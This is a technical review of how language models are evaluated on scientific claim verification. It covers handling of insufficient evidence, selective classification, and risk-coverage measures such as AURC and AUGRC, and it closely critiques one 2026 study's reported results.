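In this real example, from one of the two datasets that Abdaljalil and colleagues use, models with equal accuracy differ in how often they give false verdicts. The gap in the last column is nearly three times its standard error. But GPT-4o also declined more often, so it may simply have been more cautious.

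An unrelated abstract is an easy test because a model can reject it by topic alone, which is seldom possible with SciFact's NEI items. Joren and colleagues ran a test closer to SciFact, using 115 general-knowledge questions and passages that often mentioned the subject of the question without answering it. They labelled the passages by hand as sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for the other 52.

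| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
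| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

All five models declined to answer far more often when the passage was insufficient, so they responded to the evidence. They still gave wrong answers to between 15% and 40% of those questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were almost equally accurate overall, with 59 and 58 correct answers, but Claude gave 21 wrong answers and Gemini gave 30. With so few questions, the difference in wrong answers could be due to chance.

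On larger datasets, models often answered correctly even though the passage was insufficient. GPT-4o did so on about 60% of such questions from HotpotQA. Some of these were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time, and for others the model could supply the missing fact from memory. Joren and colleagues conclude that a question-answering system should not always decline when the evidence is insufficient, because it would lose these correct answers. This argument doesn't apply to scientific verification, where NEI is the correct answer when the evidence is insufficient.

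In October 2026, Krishna and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and four small models. They wrote 14 medical test cases, each with a fixed claim and some initial evidence, and then added one more passage to each. GPT-5.5 ignored the passage about relapsed patients when judging the olaparib claim, and it detected the conflict over vitamin D. It did equally well on two other claims with out-of-scope evidence and two with conflicting results, in all five runs of each. Recent models may therefore handle simple cases of partial and conflicting evidence well, although six claims are too few to estimate an error rate.

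GPT-5.5 did worse when the added passage was a second report of the same trial. For example, the initial evidence on erenumab, a migraine drug, came from the STRIVE trial. The researchers added either a later analysis of STRIVE or the results of a different trial, ARISE. When asked directly which addition was independent, GPT-5.5 chose ARISE every time. But when asked separately to judge the combined evidence, it counted the later STRIVE analysis as independent confirmation in all five runs. The same happened with the other two claims in the original version of this test.

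Accuracy may not reveal that a model has counted one trial twice. The evidence may still support the claim, so the verdict can be correct even though the model overestimates its strength. The mistake would change the verdict only under a standard that required two independent trials.

### Comparing models with systematic reviews

Systematic reviews are a demanding test because reviewers must decide how much a group of studies proves. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The models received the underlying studies but not the reviews.

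Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. Two further answers cover different kinds of insufficient evidence. "Insufficient data" means no study had enough data on the comparison, and "uncertain effect" means the reviewers analysed the data but could not reach a definite conclusion.

The best model, DeepSeek V3, agreed with the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 60.4%. On average, models did best when the reviewers found a higher or lower outcome, somewhat worse on "no difference" and "insufficient data", and worst on "uncertain effect", where they often chose a definite result instead. So they were better at identifying missing data than data that were too weak for a definite answer. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

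Accuracy also rose with the certainty the reviewers assigned to the evidence. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions when every study agreed with the review's conclusion and on 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues interpret this as a lack of scepticism towards weak studies. But they measured agreement by asking DeepSeek V3 to answer each question from one study at a time. If the model misread the studies, both the measured agreement and its final score would fall, so the figures probably exaggerate how much conflict between studies affects accuracy.

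The models also had less information than the reviewers. Full text was available for 114 of the 329 articles, and the models had only abstracts for the rest. A reviewer may call an effect uncertain because of a flaw described in a trial's methods section but not in its abstract. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in evidence rather than poor judgement.

### Is sufficiency just a convention?

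One could object that there is no fact about how much evidence is enough. Annotators choose a standard, and readers who apply a stricter one are marked wrong.

Tests use different rules for missing evidence. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) puts the burden of proof on the claim in ProClaim-eval, a test of scientific claims. A substantive absence of evidence therefore counts as "refute", which here means only that there are no grounds to accept the claim.

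| Rule | Evidence absent | Evidence conflicting or inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | NEI | "conflicting evidence" if it conflicts |
| ProClaim-eval | "refute" | "uncertain" |
| MedEvidence | "insufficient data" | "uncertain effect" |
| Joren and colleagues | insufficient | insufficient |
| System of Abdaljalil and colleagues on SciFact | NEI | "refutes" if both sides are strong |

Two readers who judge evidence equally well can get very different accuracy scores if they apply different standards for when it suffices. Suppose they agree exactly on how strongly the evidence supports each of 100 claims. They put the probability of support above 95% for 50 claims, between 80% and 95% for 20, and below 80% for 30. If the annotators require 80%, a reader who also requires 80% scores 100%, while one who requires 95% answers NEI on 20 supported claims and scores 80%. If the annotators require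 95%, the scores are reversed.

The objection is partly right. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* has a category of "debatable" errors, in which the correct label depends on an interpretation that the annotators' guidelines leave open. High agreement between annotators doesn't remove the problem, since they may simply have learned the same convention.

But some failures don't depend on how strict the standard for sufficient evidence is. A passage that is sufficient under a strict standard is also sufficient under a more lenient one, and removing it can't make the evidence stronger. Flan-T5 answered "yes" or "no" to every PubMedQA question both with and without the abstract, so it was giving verdicts regardless of whether it had any evidence, not applying an unusually lenient standard.

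Researchers can also tell a model which standard to use and see whether its errors disappear. Krishna and colleagues instructed models to group reports by trial. On two further claims, GPT-5.5 had counted a repeated trial as independent in four of five runs, but it never did so after the instruction, so it may have lacked only an explicit rule. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, continued to make the error in every run even with the instruction. Polzak and colleagues told models to consider each study's design and population and to grade the strength of its evidence, but the models still did worse when the evidence was weak.

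## Selective risk and coverage

Researchers can use selective classification, the study of systems that may withhold an answer, to test whether a model is less confident when it is wrong. They rank the model's answers by confidence, remove the least confident ones and count the errors among the rest.

### Origins

Some of the earliest research was on machines that read printed text. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) looked for the best way to recognise characters distorted by poor printing or noise. Chow considered both minimising the expected loss when the loss for every outcome is known and minimising errors when the machine rejects a fixed share of the characters.

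If the penalties for wrong and withheld answers are known, the best policy is Chow's rule, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states formally. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *d* for a withheld one. The system should withhold its answer if the most likely label has a probability of 1 − *d* or less. For the earlier claim whose most likely label had a probability of 45%, it should withhold the answer if *d* is 0.55 or less.

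The rule needs exact probabilities. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns against using it when the probabilities are only estimates, as they are for language models. A model that is right 70% of the time when it reports 95% confidence would answer too often.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the field's current name, selective classification, and studied the risk-coverage trade-off. They focused especially on systems that never make an error. Their method starts with a set of candidate rules, one of which is assumed to be correct. It keeps every rule that fits the training data and answers only when all of these agree, so its answers can't be wrong. The method withholds fewer answers as the training data grow if the set of candidates is finite, but it may have to withhold every answer if the set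 is infinite.

Scientific verification doesn't meet their assumption, since annotators disagree about some labels and no known rule gets every claim right. A more practical approach is to accept some errors and limit their number. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition by adding a confidence threshold to a trained network. They preferred to limit the error rate because costs are often hard to specify, for example when a car's autopilot hands control back to the driver.

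### From a threshold to a curve

A selective classifier has three parts. The predictor gives an answer to every item, the confidence score attaches a number to each answer, and the threshold determines which answers the system gives. It gives an answer if the confidence score is at or above the threshold, and otherwise abstains. Then:

- coverage = answers given / all items
- selective risk = wrong answers given / answers given

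An NEI that the system gives counts as an answer in both formulas.

Suppose a model answers ten items, six of them correctly. The table lists the answers from most to least confident and shows what happens as lowering the threshold lets the system give one more answer at a time.

| Answers given | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
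| Coverage | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Selective risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Plotting the bottom row against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. At the right-hand end, the risk is always one minus the accuracy, so a forced-answer accuracy score describes a single point on the curve.

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed summarising the curve by the area under it, or AURC. If *R*ₖ is the selective risk when the system gives its *k* most confident answers out of *n*, then

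AURC = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ) / *n*.

For the ten answers above, this is 0.201. A lower AURC is better.

### When abstaining can't raise risk

Abstaining is useful only if the withheld answers are wrong more often than the ones that remain. Abdaljalil and colleagues state this as a condition they call rank-calibration. For any two thresholds, answers with confidence between them must be wrong at least as often as answers at or above the higher one. Only the order of the confidence scores matters, so they don't have to be accurate probabilities.

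Under this condition, raising the threshold can't increase selective risk. To see why, take a lower threshold *τ*₁ and a higher one *τ*₂. Let *w* be the share of the answers given at *τ*₁ that the system would still give at *τ*₂, and let *R*_mid be the error rate of the answers between the thresholds. The risk at *τ*₁ is a weighted average of two error rates:

*R*(*τ*₁) = *w* *R*(*τ*₂) + (1 − *w*) *R*_mid.

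Subtracting *R*(*τ*₂) from both sides gives

*R*(*τ*₁) − *R*(*τ*₂) = (1 − *w*) (*R*_mid − *R*(*τ*₂)).

The condition requires *R*_mid to be at least *R*(*τ*₂), so the right-hand side can't be negative. The risk at the higher threshold is therefore no greater than the risk at the lower one.

The same equation shows that if *R*_mid is smaller than *R*(*τ*₂), raising the threshold increases risk. The condition is therefore necessary as well as sufficient, and the theorem comes close to restating its own assumption. We need data, rather than the theorem, to determine whether a particular confidence score works.

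In the ten answers above, withholding the ninth as well as the tenth raises risk from 0.33 to 0.38, because the ninth is right. An increase like this is normal in a small sample, but a confidence score can also fail systematically. Suppose a model answers 100 claims and gets 40 wrong. If 36 of the errors are among its 80 most confident answers, withholding the other 20 raises risk from 40% to 45%.

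This could happen with Abdaljalil and colleagues' confidence score, because correct NEI answers are often among the first to be withheld. On PubMedQA, all six of their systems had a higher error rate at 80% coverage than at full coverage.

Risk can also fall overall while rising for one type of item. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows how this can happen when a model is right more than half the time on average but less than half the time in one group. The table gives an invented example for claim verification, in which the system withholds its 40 least confident answers.

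| Claims | Wrong at full coverage | Wrong after withholding 40 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supported or refuted | 14 of 70 (20%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| NEI | 18 of 30 (60%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| All | 32 of 100 (32%) | 13 of 60 (22%) |

The overall curve for this system would look good, even though the system is wrong more often than before when it answers a claim that the evidence can't settle.

### The best possible curve

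For a given accuracy *a*, the best confidence score ranks every right answer above every wrong one. As coverage rises from zero to *a*, the system gives only right answers, so its risk is zero. At any higher coverage *c*, the answers include all the right ones, a share *a* of all items, and a share *c* − *a* that are wrong. The risk is therefore

(*c* − *a*) / *c* = 1 − *a*/*c*.

The lowest possible AURC is the area under this part of the curve, from coverage *a* to 1. The integral of 1 is 1 − *a*, and the integral of *a*/*c* is −*a* ln *a*, so

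lowest AURC = (1 − *a*) + *a* ln *a*.

Geifman and colleagues derived the same formula, written in terms of the error rate. It closely approximates the exact sum for large test sets. For an image classifier they tested on 10,000 pictures, the exact sum was 0.04802 and the formula gave 0.04800.

Suppose two models are both right 60% of the time. One ranks its answers perfectly by confidence, so its AURC is 0.4 + 0.6 ln 0.6 = 0.0935 and its risk at coverage 0.8 is 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25. The other has random confidence scores. Withholding its least confident answers removes right and wrong ones in proportion, so, apart from chance variation, its risk is 0.40 at every coverage and its AURC is also 0.40. The table also shows the worst case, in which every wrong answer ranks above every right one.

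| Ranking, with accuracy 0.6 | Risk at coverage 0.6 | Risk at coverage 0.8 | Risk at coverage 1 | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.0935 |
| Random | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.4000 |
| Reversed | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.7665 |

The models in all three rows have the same accuracy and could give identical answers. If a user passes the lowest-ranked 40% of claims to a human expert, none of the remaining answers are wrong with the perfect ranking, while two-thirds are wrong with the reversed one.

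The formula can also be used to check published results, because no ranking of the same answers can produce a lower area. If a reported AURC is clearly below (1 − *a*) + *a* ln *a*, either the accuracy and the AURC come from different sets of answers or the calculation left out part of the curve.

An AURC calculation can easily omit part of the curve when many answers have the same confidence. A threshold can't separate tied answers, so if half of them share the highest score, coverage can't fall between 0 and 0.5. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found a published program that treated risk as zero in this gap. If 20% of the tied answers were wrong, this would reduce AURC by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The paper's own program instead holds risk constant from the lowest measured coverage down to zero.

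The same paper criticises another program for ranking tied answers in an arbitrary order, which adds noise. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, avoids this noise by using the expected risk over random orderings of the tied answers.

### Objections to AURC

AURC combines accuracy with the quality of the confidence ranking, so it can't show which of them makes a system good. A model with 90% accuracy and random confidence has an AURC of 0.10, while a model with 60% accuracy and a perfect ranking has nearly the same AURC, 0.0935.

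AUROC measures the ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. But AUROC ignores accuracy, so a model that is nearly always wrong can still score 1.

Geifman and colleagues tried to make AURC comparable across problems by subtracting the lowest value possible at the model's accuracy. The result, excess AURC, is zero for a perfect ranking at any accuracy. But a random ranking at accuracy *a* has an AURC of 1 − *a*, so its excess AURC is −*a* ln *a*, which still depends on accuracy. A random ranking has an excess AURC of 0.095 at 90% accuracy and 0.306 at 60%.

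*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) corrects this by dividing excess AURC by its value for a random ranking. A perfect ranking then scores 0 and a random one scores 1, regardless of accuracy. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) uses this normalised version for language models because plain AURC depends on how often the models are wrong.

The mixture matters less if two models are equally accurate. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, in this case, one model's risk-coverage curve is better throughout exactly when its ROC curve, from which AUROC is calculated, is better throughout. But even small differences in accuracy matter. Around 40% accuracy, one more percentage point lowers the best possible AURC by about 0.009, so an AURC difference of that size between two models may come from accuracy alone.

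Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to how heavily AURC weights errors made with high confidence. An error in the top-ranked answer raises the risk at every coverage, and raises it most at low coverage, where few answers are given. In the ten-answer example, moving an error from fourth to first place raises AURC by 0.183, compared with 0.038 for moving one from tenth to seventh.

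They propose replacing selective risk with "generalized risk", the number of wrong answers given divided by all items, including those on which the system abstains. The area under the new curve is AUGRC. Moving an error up three places among ten answers now adds 0.03 wherever it starts. AUGRC also has a simple formula:

AUGRC = *a*(1 − *a*)(1 − AUROC) + ½(1 − *a*)².

AUGRC is half the probability that, of two randomly chosen answers, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. It combines accuracy and confidence ranking, but improving either one while the other stays the same always improves the score.

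| System | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, random ranking | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1000 | 0.0948 | 0.0500 |
| Less accurate, perfect ranking | 0.6 | 1 | 0.0935 | 0 | 0.0800 |
| Less accurate, random ranking | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4000 | 0.3065 | 0.2000 |

AURC places the model in the second row slightly ahead of the one in the first, while AUGRC places it clearly behind.

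AURC doesn't always improve when accuracy and ranking do. Traub and colleagues found an example on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, where one system had higher accuracy and better ranking than another but a worse AURC. Of its 446 errors, four highly confident ones were largely responsible for the poor AURC. The pictures behind such errors were ambiguous or had the wrong gold label, so AURC may exaggerate the effect of labelling mistakes.

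In a comparison of 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which scores were in the top three on five of the six. The rankings were stable across 500 resamplings of the test data, so chance in the selection of test images doesn't explain the changes.

These results show that the choice of measure matters, but not that AUGRC is always better. A doctor who reads a single verdict wants to know how often such verdicts are wrong, which is selective risk. An organisation that checks thousands of claims may care more about the total number of errors that get through, which generalized risk measures. AUGRC also isn't independent evidence about ranking. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that AUGRC always puts systems of equal accuracy in the same order as AUROC.

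Neither area accounts for some errors being worse than others if every wrong answer counts as one error. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and therefore the same AURC and excess AURC, even if one makes worse errors. For example, the cautious and bold models from earlier make different kinds of errors, but both have a risk of 0.40 at full coverage.

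Selective risk can weight errors unequally. El-Yaniv and Wiener define it as the average loss on the answers given, for any loss between 0 and 1. With a loss of 1 for a false verdict and 0.2 for an unnecessary NEI, the risk at full coverage is 0.128 for the cautious model and 0.344 for the bold one. A researcher could draw the whole curve this way, but would have to choose the losses first.

### The same answers with another confidence score

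A risk-coverage curve depends on the confidence score as well as the model. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first score was the highest probability the network assigned to any label. The second was how much the network's output varied when it was run repeatedly with random parts switched off. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second.

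A poor risk-coverage curve may reflect the choice of confidence score rather than a limit of the model, since another score might separate the model's right and wrong answers better. The score could be the probability of the words in the model's answer, the confidence it states when asked, or how often its answers agree when the same question is repeated. To compare models fairly, researchers should obtain the score in the same way for each one, and ideally try more than one way.

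Abdaljalil and colleagues use one method throughout, but it measures the language models only indirectly. For every model, the same separate program produces the probabilities behind both the answer and its confidence. A model's ability to predict its own errors can affect the results only through how the model words the conditions and which ones it marks as critical. The six systems could therefore have similar curves because they share this program.

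### Choosing the threshold

A selective classifier needs a confidence threshold. Picking the threshold that gives the best result on the same items used to measure risk makes the system look better than it is, because that result is partly luck. In the earlier example of ten answers, the three most confident are all right, so a threshold just below them appears to give zero risk. But if answers with such high confidence were wrong 20% of the time, three right answers in a row would still occur about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

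Geifman and El-Yaniv designed a method that avoids this. The user sets a target error rate and an acceptable probability of exceeding it. The method tries a series of thresholds on one set of labelled items and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate for each. It makes each limit more conservative to account for the number of thresholds it tries. On CIFAR-10, they chose thresholds using about 5,000 images and tested them on another 5,000, with the probability of exceeding the target set at 0.1%.

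| Target risk | Risk on the pictures used to choose | Risk on new pictures | Coverage on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.79% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.60% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 3% | 2.60% | 2.61% | 89.7% |
| 4% | 3.62% | 3.80% | 93.2% |
| 5% | 4.54% | 4.86% | 96.0% |
| 6% | 5.26% | 5.72% | 97.8% |

The risk on new pictures was below the target in all six rows, but in five of them it was higher than on the pictures used to choose the threshold. All six rows use the same two sets of pictures, so the new set may have been slightly harder.

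The guarantee applies only if new items come from the same source as those used to choose the threshold. If the threshold was chosen on SciFact, the error rate might not hold for claims from social media. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) therefore reports the average gap between the risk on test items and the target risk, over a range of targets.

Researchers don't need separate data to draw a whole curve, because they aren't selecting a threshold. They also don't need it to compare models at a coverage fixed in advance, such as 80%, because they can find the 80% most confident answers without the gold labels. But if they use the curve to choose and report the coverage at which their system does best, they need new items to measure how well it works there.

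## The 2026 experiment behind the argument

The six language models that Abdaljalil and colleagues compared only split each claim or question into conditions. The same separate program and rules did everything else for all six, including deciding the verdicts. The published accuracies therefore measure six versions of one system.

This design matters for the argument's first two premises, about the narrow range of scores and the differences in reliability behind them.

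### How the system reaches a verdict

The sample entry for SciFact on Hugging Face is a claim that the 1,000 Genomes Project makes it possible to map rare genetic variants, which have larger effects than common ones. The language model might split this into two conditions, one that the project can map rare variants and another that rare variants have larger effects. It usually writes two to four conditions per claim and marks 60–70% of them as critical. The auditor, a small language model called DeBERTa, then compares each condition with each sentence of evidence. The evidence for this claim is two sentences from the cited abstract, so two conditions would require four comparisons.

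The auditor learned from general-purpose sentence pairs, and the researchers didn't train it further on biomedical text. They argue that it only has to judge whether one text follows from another, but that judgement often takes specialist knowledge. In an example from Wadden and colleagues, the reader must know that troponin is a protein found in heart muscle and that high levels indicate heart injury. An auditor without this knowledge could mark a well-supported condition as missing, whichever language model wrote it.

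Abdaljalil and colleagues justify the rules by the cost of errors. If "supports" and "refutes" are the only possible answers, the expected loss from answering "supports" is P(refuted) × ℓ_fs, and from answering "refutes" it is P(supported) × ℓ_fr. "Supports" is therefore the better answer only if

P(supported) / P(refuted) > ℓ_fs / ℓ_fr.

If a false "supports" is three times as harmful as a false "refutes", the system should answer "supports" only when the probability of support is above 75%. The rules are generally cautious, but they aren't based on any such ratio and would give the same verdicts whether it were three to one or a hundred to one.

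Each critical condition has a gap between its entailment and contradiction probabilities, and the confidence score is the largest of these gaps. The researchers also describe using the smallest or average gap instead. In the earlier example of a claim with one supported condition and one missing one, the gaps were 0.91 and 0.01, so the confidence is 0.91 using the largest gap, 0.46 using the average and 0.01 using the smallest. Either alternative would have flagged the partial evidence, but the published results all use the largest gap.

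### The results

The table gives the main results. Risk at full coverage is one minus accuracy.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Risk, full coverage | Risk at 0.9 | Risk at 0.8 | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | Flan-T5-large | 0.560 | 0.374 | 0.440 | 0.451 | 0.463 | 0.389 |
| PubMedQA | GPT-4o-mini | 0.485 | 0.355 | 0.515 | 0.542 | 0.560 | 0.411 |
| PubMedQA | DeepSeek | 0.440 | 0.312 | 0.560 | 0.575 | 0.590 | 0.444 |
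| PubMedQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.633 | 0.619 | 0.429 |
| PubMedQA | Mistral Large | 0.375 | 0.275 | 0.625 | 0.651 | 0.663 | 0.443 |
| PubMedQA | GPT-5.2 | 0.350 | 0.254 | 0.650 | 0.675 | 0.656 | 0.464 |
| SciFact | Mistral Large | 0.405 | 0.192 | 0.595 | 0.549 | 0.506 | 0.221 |
| SciFact | DeepSeek | 0.400 | 0.191 | 0.600 | 0.561 | 0.506 | 0.224 |
| SciFact | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.400 | 0.190 | 0.600 | 0.556 | 0.506 | 0.225 |
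| SciFact | Flan-T5-large | 0.395 | 0.189 | 0.605 | 0.551 | 0.496 | 0.228 |
| SciFact | GPT-4o-mini | 0.395 | 0.189 | 0.605 | 0.561 | 0.506 | 0.223 |
| SciFact | GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 0.189 | 0.605 | 0.559 | 0.506 | 0.226 |

Every accuracy is a multiple of 0.005, which suggests that each test had 200 items. If so, the best system on SciFact got 81 claims right and the worst got 79.

The researchers also tested GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large with parts of the system removed in turn. Without decomposition, the auditor checks the whole claim as a single condition. Without the auditor, nothing checks the evidence, and the system falls back on a non-committal answer with minimal confidence. Without abstention, the system has to give a definite answer every time.

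| Part removed | Model | PubMedQA accuracy | PubMedQA AURC | PubMedQA risk at 0.8 | SciFact accuracy | SciFact macro-F1 | SciFact AURC | SciFact risk at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | both | 0.550 | 0.444 | 0.472 | 0.395 | 0.189 | 0.227 | 0.502 |
| Auditor | both | 0.175 | 0.413 | 0.660 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Abstention | GPT-5.2 | 0.340 | 0.471 | 0.717 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.843 | 1.000 |
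| Abstention | Mistral Large | 0.395 | 0.466 | 0.663 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.833 | 1.000 |

### Do the accuracies differ little?

Accuracy and macro-F1 poorly separate the models on SciFact, where the whole range is one percentage point. On PubMedQA, the range is 21 points. With 200 questions, the gap between Flan-T5 and GPT-5.2 is more than four times its standard error, so accuracy clearly separates the best system from the worst. Abdaljalil and colleagues nevertheless call this "slightly higher variance" and emphasise that no model leads on both datasets.

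Flan-T5 ranks first on PubMedQA but ties for last on SciFact, so no model leads on both datasets. Its SciFact rank depends on one or two claims, which makes this weak evidence that the models' ranking changes between datasets.

The PubMedQA scores are also very low. A program that always answers "yes" gets 55.2% of the labelled questions right. Five of the six systems score below that, and Flan-T5 is less than a percentage point above it. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the sample seems to contain a larger share of "maybe" questions than the full set. The non-committal answer was right on 17.5% of the sample, whereas "maybe" makes up 11% of the labelled questions. If the other questions had the usual proportions of "yes" and "no", always answering "yes" would score about 51%, still more than every system except Flan-T5.

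On macro-F1, all six models beat the program that always answers "yes", which scores 0.237 on the full set. GPT-5.2 beats it by less than 0.02.

GPT-5.2's 35% is close to what random guessing among three labels would give. The model is much better than this at reading abstracts. GPT-3.5, a model several years older, got 61.2% when Wen and colleagues simply gave it the question and the right abstract, so GPT-5.2's low score must come mainly from the system around the model.

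The test without decomposition supports this. Removing the conditions that the larger models wrote raises accuracy on PubMedQA from 35% to 55% for GPT-5.2 and from 37.5% to 55% for Mistral Large. The two systems then have identical results, as they should, because the auditor and the rules alone determine them.

The rules may explain this. The auditor checks each condition against every sentence of the abstract, and one contradicted critical condition produces a "no". Suppose each comparison has a 1% chance of finding a false contradiction, and the errors are independent. For a ten-sentence abstract, the chance of at least one false contradiction is 10% with one condition (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 26% with three (1 − 0.99³⁰). A model that writes more conditions, or more specific ones, would therefore produce more false "no" answers, even if each condition were sensible.

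Abdaljalil and colleagues report that Flan-T5 wrote fewer speculative conditions than the other models. Its 56% accuracy is close to the 55% the auditor achieves alone, so it may have had an advantage mostly because it interfered less.

The researchers give a different explanation for why the results were better without decomposition. They say that a single broad condition makes the system less certain, so it abstains earlier and answers fewer borderline cases. Earlier abstention can't explain the rise in accuracy, which counts every answer, or the fall in risk at a fixed coverage of 0.8, where the system answers the same share of questions either way.

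On SciFact, removing the conditions barely changes the score. The auditor alone scores 0.395, the same as three of the full systems and at most two claims below the others. The researchers reasonably kept the auditor constant to isolate the effect of the language model, but the models had almost no effect here, so the narrow range of scores is little evidence of how well they verify claims.

### Does AURC reveal differences that accuracy hides?

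The second premise requires models with similar accuracy to differ in reliability. On SciFact, the models have almost equal accuracy, and their AURC ranges only from 0.221 to 0.228. The three systems with an accuracy of 0.395 have AURCs within 0.005 of each other.

AURC has a wider range on PubMedQA, 0.075, but it ranks the systems much as accuracy does, so its ranking adds little information. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.83. The only difference is that DeepSeek drops from third on accuracy to fifth on AURC, just behind Mistral Large.

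The comparison of DeepSeek with Llama best supports the premise. DeepSeek is four points more accurate, but Llama has the lower AURC (0.429 compared with 0.444). DeepSeek still has the lower risk at coverages of 0.8 and 0.9. Llama's advantage must therefore come from lower coverages, for which the paper plots curves but doesn't tabulate risks.

Abdaljalil and colleagues single out Flan-T5 as more reliable than its accuracy suggests. It has the lowest AURC on PubMedQA, but also the highest accuracy. On SciFact, its AURC is the highest (worst) of the six models, although its risk at 0.8 coverage is the lowest by one point. The researchers attribute its good results to a greater tendency to abstain, but at a fixed coverage every model withholds the same share of answers.

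Dividing excess AURC by its value for a random ranking removes the effect of accuracy, giving 0 for perfect confidence scores and 1 for random ones. On PubMedQA the result is 0.84 for Flan-T5, 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.68 for DeepSeek, 0.53 for Llama, 0.51 for Mistral Large and 0.49 for GPT-5.2. Ranking the systems from best to worst on this measure exactly reverses their ranking by accuracy. Taken at face value, GPT-5.2, the least accurate system, has the most informative confidence scores. That would be a real difference that accuracy hides, but in the opposite direction from the one the paper describes.

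However, the areas themselves seem wrong. Without the auditor, every answer has the same minimal confidence, so any threshold keeps either all of them or none. On PubMedQA, 82.5% of these answers are wrong, so risk should be 0.825 at any coverage, and AURC should also be 0.825. The published figures are 0.660 for risk at 0.8 coverage and 0.413 for AURC. A straight line from zero risk at zero coverage to 0.825 at full coverage would give these values (0.8 × 0.825 = 0.660 and 0.825 / 2 = 0.4125). The calculation apparently assigned zero risk to answering nothing, then joined that point to the one at full coverage.

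The SciFact results without abstention suggest a similar error. Every answer is wrong, so the area should be 1, but the published values are 0.843 and 0.833.

Such a line lowers AURC most when many answers share the highest confidence and most of those answers are wrong. If GPT-5.2's risk on PubMedQA were 0.65 at every coverage, its AURC should be 0.65. The line would reduce this to the published 0.464 if the highest threshold that kept any answers kept 57% of them, because 0.65 × (1 − 0.57/2) is about 0.464. The confidence scores could therefore appear informative only because of how AURC was calculated. This could be checked using the individual confidence scores, which the researchers say they recorded.

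### Withholding answers on PubMedQA

The risks at fixed coverage depend much less on the part of the curve near zero. On PubMedQA, all six systems have a higher risk at coverages of 0.9 and 0.8 than at full coverage, although Abdaljalil and colleagues write that on both datasets abstaining "reduces error among answered predictions by a substantial margin", often by half.

If a system has risk *R*₁ at full coverage and *R*₀.₈ at a coverage of 0.8, its error rate on the withheld fifth is (*R*₁ − 0.8*R*₀.₈) / 0.2.

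| Model on PubMedQA | Wrong among the 80% given | Wrong among the 20% withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 59% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62% | 52% |
| Mistral Large | 66% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 63% |

In every row, the answers the system withheld were right more often than the ones it gave. The rank-calibration condition requires the opposite. The researchers nevertheless use their theorem about this condition to explain "the monotone risk–coverage curves observed empirically".

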